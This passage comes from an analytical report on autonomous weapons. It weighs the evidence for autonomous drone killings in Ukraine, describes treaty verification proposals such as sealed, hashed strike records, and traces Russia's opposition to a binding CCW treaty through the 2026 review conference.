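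The evidence still has gaps. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a building and exploded short of its target, so the point of impact does not show what the software had selected. Ukraine, a party to the war, supplied the analysis. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the hardware was, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. Even so, investigators had a kind of evidence about the mode of attack that the UN panel never published for Libya.

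### The Ukrainian test reported in June 2026

A month before the Zaporizhzhia strike, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test from about mid-2024. Soldiers sent ten quadcopters to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, where the drones switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they were to attack any target they found. fivenewscrypto's *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports that no video showed what they attacked. Drones with human pilots searched afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them.

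The only evidence about the weapon's operating mode here is one man's account, and the deaths are inferred. Soldiers near Bakhmut were dying from many causes in 2024. Without pictures from before or during the attack, no one can tell from the bodies which weapon killed these soldiers, let alone how it selected them.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported that a manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings, then added "if true" two paragraphs later. Gerald Mako noted in the same journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing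 looser rules with defence companies. The ban gives Kyiv a reason to stay silent, and a developer could gain from looser rules, so neither Kyiv's silence nor Kokhanovskyy's account settles what happened.

### Why inspectors cannot check in advance

A treaty that banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely controlled ones would face the same problem of proof, because the same aircraft can attack under an operator's control on one flight and choose its own target on the next. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wrote that converting a remotely controlled weapon to an autonomous one could be as simple as flipping a software switch. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who favour a ban.

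Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that a ban on all armed drones would be much easier to verify, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and attachment points for weapons. But about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. To verify a ban on autonomy alone, inspectors would have to read the control software. Armed forces would consider that far too intrusive, and they could quickly upload a different version after the inspectors left. Altmann concludes that nobody can confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously.

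Some weapons bans work without such checks. Gubrud and Altmann cite the prohibitions on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect although the agreements contain no compliance measures. Whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work that way depends on how much an army would gain by cheating. A munition that keeps finding targets after the enemy jams its link could give an army a considerable advantage. Altmann argues that in arms control, fear of a cheating opponent can push even an honest state to keep forbidden weapons in secret.

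### Sealed records of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking attacks afterwards. Their scheme, which Altmann developed further in 2024, works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A program converts this record, R, into a short code, H(R), known as a hash. Changing a single bit of R would change the code, and nobody can reconstruct R from it.
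3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the code with the time of the attack command. The station also sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes, while the army keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, the inspectors choose an attack, at random or because it looked suspicious, and request its record. If the hash of the record they receive equals H(R), nobody has altered it since the attack. The command must also have come before the weapon fired.

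Suspicious signs could include a reaction too fast for a person or a swarm that would need an unrealistic number of operators. Altmann expects little extra cost because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

Such a treaty would require the state using a weapon to show that a person controlled it, whereas in Libya outsiders would have had to show that nobody controlled the Kargu-2. Mako warns that autonomous weapons may leave no operator logs or video, but under the treaty a missing record would itself be grounds for suspicion.

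Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all remotely operated weapons, but an army could still fly unregistered drones without glass boxes. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they expect national intelligence services to detect violations large enough to threaten a state's security. But the Ukrainian test, if it happened as described, involved only ten quadcopters and stayed out of public view for two years.

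A genuine record could also show a person approving a strike without real judgement. The video would help inspectors judge whether the operator had time to look, but it could not show what the operator understood. Gubrud and Altmann would try to prevent such approvals by requiring commanders to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. That standard might exclude a Lancet strike in which the operator accepted a target the software had marked.

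Loitering munitions pose a further difficulty because they destroy their own glass boxes. Altmann suggests that the munition send its data to the control station just before the attack, and acknowledges that the rules still need work. Jamming could stop that transmission. If a Lancet lost its link after the operator had confirmed a vehicle, the record would show the confirmation but not whether the munition kept that vehicle as its target.

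Altmann considers a lack of political will the main obstacle. The UN panel's experience supports him, since the panel found that Turkey either did not answer its questions about arms supplies or answered without detail. An organisation that depended on states to hand over strike records could get the same response.

### Wreckage, weapons reviews and visible limits

Investigators who cannot get records can still study debris. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) calls for post-attack verification that draws on drone forensics. The Zaporizhzhia case shows how much this can reveal when drones fail to explode and their computers are unencrypted. An army that wanted to hide an autonomous mode could encrypt the software and leave an antenna in place. The wreck would then look much like a Lancet's and would not show whether a person or the software had chosen the target.

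States can also review a weapon before they field it, testing how it behaves and whether soldiers could use it lawfully. A scenario compendium from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, could give reviewers common cases. Puscas (2026), in *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, presents it as a way to examine legal compliance in concrete combat situations. Mako objects that military institutions write rules for a piece of equipment and then buy it, but a software update a week later can greatly expand what it does. States would have to review the weapon again after each significant update, and other governments would still have to trust the state that conducted the review.

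Bode and Watts recommend limits on target type, area and duration, which outsiders can partly observe. Range and battery life limit where a munition can search and for how long. A tighter limit, such as one square kilometre for five minutes, would exist only in the mission software, so inspectors would need records to check it. They could observe the target more easily after a strike, but could not tell from a dead soldier whether a person or a program had selected him. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would therefore still require proof of which mode the munition was in.

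A control link is easier to inspect than targeting software. If a treaty required every armed drone to carry one, the Molniya drones found in Zaporizhzhia would have failed inspection because they had no antennas. A Lancet would pass even if its software could also choose targets without the link.

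## Why does Russia oppose a binding treaty, and do these weapons explain it?

Russia has resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons for years. It refused most plainly on 27 September 2021, five months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In a working paper for the CCW, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), it declared itself "against developing a legally binding international instrument" and against any moratorium on these weapons. It repeated most of its reasons in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, often in the same words.

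### Russia's arguments and the replies

Russia mainly argues that international humanitarian law already fully covers autonomous weapons and needs no adapting. Under that law, attackers must spare civilians, keep expected harm proportionate and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Additional Protocol I of 1977 also obliges states to review new weapons before adopting them. Russia says it has a national system for these reviews. It rejects a common procedure for them and points out that states need not publish their results, so other governments cannot check them.

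Treaty supporters agree that the law applies, but they object that it places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, and so may leave nobody accountable when software makes the choice. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the CCW's expert group, summarised that view for Reuters in a report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). Russia answers that the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible. That answer works less well if the weapon does something the official could not have foreseen, which is why the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

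Russia also objects that states have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. In 2024 it proposed a narrow one, covering only a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance normally includes munitions, so the KUB and the Lancet could fall outside this definition regardless of how they select targets. Russia also argues that existing highly automated systems should not be treated as a special category to be banned. Its objection about definitions has been weaker since September 2026, when the expert group, including Russia, agreed on a working description.

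The disagreement over human control is mostly about who sets the standard. Russia accepts that people must keep control, but it wants each state to choose the "forms and methods" and dismisses "meaningful human control" as a political phrase with no basis in law. Its own list of suitable methods includes limits on targets, area and duration, which Bode and Watts also recommend. Other states could hold Russia to such limits under a treaty, but not under Russia's approach.

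Russia's 2024 submission also recommends that operators monitor autonomous weapons continuously and be able to stop a mission by command. ZALA advertises that the Lancet can complete its attack after losing its link, but a Lancet doing so could not meet that recommendation. Neither could the drones without antennas found in Zaporizhzhia. Russia might reply that the recommendation applies only to weapons that fit its narrow definition.

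Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could make fewer mistakes than people and so reduce harm to civilians. It lists the operator's mental and physical state and "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" as sources of error. Many treaty supporters want those attitudes to remain part of decisions to use force. Sri Lanka told a CCW meeting in September 2026 that states must never delegate life-and-death decisions to machines.

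Gerald Mako disputes the humanitarian benefit in his Lieber Institute article, citing a 120 per cent rise in civilian casualties from short-range drones in 2025. But people steered many of those drones, and deliberately steered some at civilians, so the figure is weak evidence about the accuracy of autonomous targeting.

Finally, Russia wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it says the main military powers are present and consensus balances humanitarian concerns against defence interests. In October 2025, Konstantin Vorontsov of the Russian foreign ministry called moving them elsewhere "counterproductive" in his *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. Supporters of a treaty reply that consensus lets a single state block an agreement. But Russia has a point that rules made without the major military powers would not restrict those powers' weapons.

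### Russia's votes in the General Assembly

Russia has no veto in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and Russia has opposed it each time.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Who joined Russia in voting no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
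| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, United States |

The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report, and the 2024 one arranged informal consultations in New York. Russia explained its 2024 vote in the Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), accusing the sponsors of trying to open a parallel track and undermine the expert group. It also complained that the text dwelt on the dangers of autonomous weapons and neglected their advantages. The 2026 resolution went further, calling on the CCW's members to begin negotiating.

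The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and 2024 and against it afterwards. Russia therefore entered the 2026 review conference with a much more powerful partner than it had two years earlier.

### The expert report of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. This description excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack determines the specific target and the timing.

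That exception would probably cover a Lancet attacking a vehicle its operator has just confirmed, or a KUB flying to the coordinates of a known target. It would not cover a Lancet sent to search an area and strike any target it recognised.

The report calls for a responsible human chain of command, suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. It also asks states to guard against automation bias and notes that responsibility cannot be transferred to a machine. In August, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had praised the draft elements for capturing much of the discussion. But according to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC also pointed out that the group had agreed on no specific prohibitions and had mostly restated general principles. A ban on unpredictable weapons was dropped despite wide support. Løvold,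 who covered the talks for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that promotes international law, calls the report heavily watered down.

### The review conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

Before the conference, an Ireland-led coalition of 50 states asked for negotiations with a fixed timetable, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 of the CCW's 128 parties as ready to negotiate.

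The first dispute was about procedure. Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the right of observers, including the European Union, to speak. On the opening Monday, Russia blocked the agenda, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

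Discussion went ahead all the same, and a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold describes how it shrank:

- By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, the sign that states disagree. Delegates had suggested "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
- On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind.
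- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer promised a binding treaty.
- Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced the verb and the other phrase was gone.

Russia's objection to the verb was consistent with its earlier position. In a paper for the CCW, Russia (2024) had offered to continue only under a "discussion mandate" and by consensus.

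The adopted document tells the expert group to write an instrument "without prejudging its nature", in the English of earlier mandates, and to recommend in 2028 whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. 日本時事新聞, which examined the final document, compares the decision with the main proposals:

| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
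| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The new mandate is a small advance on the old one because the group now has to write the instrument itself, not just its "elements". But the group must still adopt its report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can stop it from recommending a protocol in 2028.

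The United States had already argued for a non-binding document in a working paper of 4 November, saying that it would be easier to update and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It saw no proven need for new legal limits. Løvold reports that American and Russian delegates both cut parts of the text during the week, although he attributes the last two deletions to Russia alone. The final sessions were closed and the official document does not identify who objected to what, so it is unclear whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate" if Russia had.

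Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but admitted that it could also be seen negatively.

The Russian state outlet Sputnik told its Chinese readers that countries had agreed to draw up an agreement regulating these weapons within two years. It quoted Stop Killer Robots and Verity Coyle, now at Human Rights Watch, expressing disappointment. Coyle said the conference had failed to act with the urgency that new rules required. Sputnik mentioned disagreements between countries but not Russia's part in them. Its headline overstated the outcome, since the mandate requires a report by 2028 and states could still reject the instrument.

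### Do diplomats mention the KUB or the Lancet?

No known CCW statement names the KUB, the Lancet or ZALA. Russia's 2021 and 2024 papers refer to "existing" automated systems but give no example. In the CCW, Ukraine and its supporters have condemned Russian attacks, but they speak of attack drones in general and list them with missiles and guided bombs. According to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings, 46 states voiced concern in November 2024 about reports that Russia was breaking its CCW obligations in Ukraine.

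Those exchanges suggest a different motive for Russia's procedural disputes. Ukraine (2024) accused Russia of misusing the rules on observers and broadcasting out of "tremendous fear" that others would again expose its violations. Ukraine is not neutral, but Russia's own complaint is consistent with that account. In September 2026 its delegate objected to observers' "accusatory, politicized statements against States Parties", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia had raised similar objections in 2024 at CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war. So the blocked agenda in November may have had more to do with criticism of the invasion than with autonomous weapons.

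### Is Russia protecting weapons such as the Lancet?

The Associated Press report carried by ABC News attributes Russia's obstruction to a desire for more freedom to develop AI weapons, which it says the United States shares. This is plausible as a general explanation, and Russia comes close to admitting it in its papers, which defend existing automated systems and warn against hindering technological progress. The narrower claim that Russia is protecting the Lancet or similar weapons is hard to reconcile with the dates.

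Russia (2018) was already arguing that existing systems with a high degree of autonomy should not count as lethal autonomous weapons. Kalashnikov first showed the KUB in February 2019 and the Lancet that June. ZALA may have been developing both by 2018, but neither had a significant combat record for Russia to defend. Russia also explicitly rejected a treaty in 2021, before the Lancet's large-scale use in Ukraine. Its arguments in 2024 were almost the same, although the Lancet had by then become one of Russia's best-known weapons.

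Rules based on the September report would also probably not restrict the Lancet as ZALA now describes it, which makes it harder to attribute Russia's opposition to the current weapon. They would matter more for a later version that struck without confirmation, and ZALA's 2026 announcements suggest an interest in most of the necessary technology. Russia may therefore want to keep the option of developing such drones. Its wish to exclude "ordnance" is the best textual evidence for this, but the word would cover bombs and missiles as well as loitering munitions.

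The United States and Israel now vote with Russia, India did so in 2023, and Britain did not back the Irish-led call for negotiations. None of them needs to protect a ZALA product, so their resistance is evidence against a special role for the Lancet. It is not evidence against military self-interest in general, because each may be protecting its own weapons.

Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher on military AI, attributes Russia's position to its identity as a great power. She argues that its leaders want other major powers, above all the United States, to recognise it as an equal. This helps explain why Russia stays active in the CCW, where the consensus rule lets it block decisions just as the United States can. It is also consistent with Russia's rejection of the word "negotiate" on the final night in Geneva, even though the text no longer settled whether the result would be binding.

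Status and military interest are hard to separate, because advanced weapons help make a state a great power. A cautious negotiator might also reject the word "negotiate" simply to stop a treaty from gathering momentum. The Lancet's success in Ukraine may have strengthened Russia's opposition but did not start it, and no public Russian document links the two.

### Routes to a treaty outside the CCW

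Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, and it has already held informal consultations in New York. The Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records a briefing that the expert group's chair gave there. A group of willing states could also negotiate on its own, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution that asked for negotiations within the CCW, so the vote does not show how many would join negotiations outside it.

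Russia could stay out of a binding treaty, as it has with the mine ban. Ukraine did join the mine ban, but announced its withdrawal in June 2025. 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unrestricted.

A CCW protocol would have the same weakness, since it would bind only the states that accept it. The convention's ban on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, 17 fewer than the convention itself. Russia could have let negotiations begin and then declined to join the result. By blocking negotiations, it avoids a rule that others could use to condemn its weapons, or that could discourage foreign customers from buying them. ZALA still shows the Lancet at arms fairs abroad, so a treaty could reduce the company's sales if enough potential buyers signed it, even if Russia did not.
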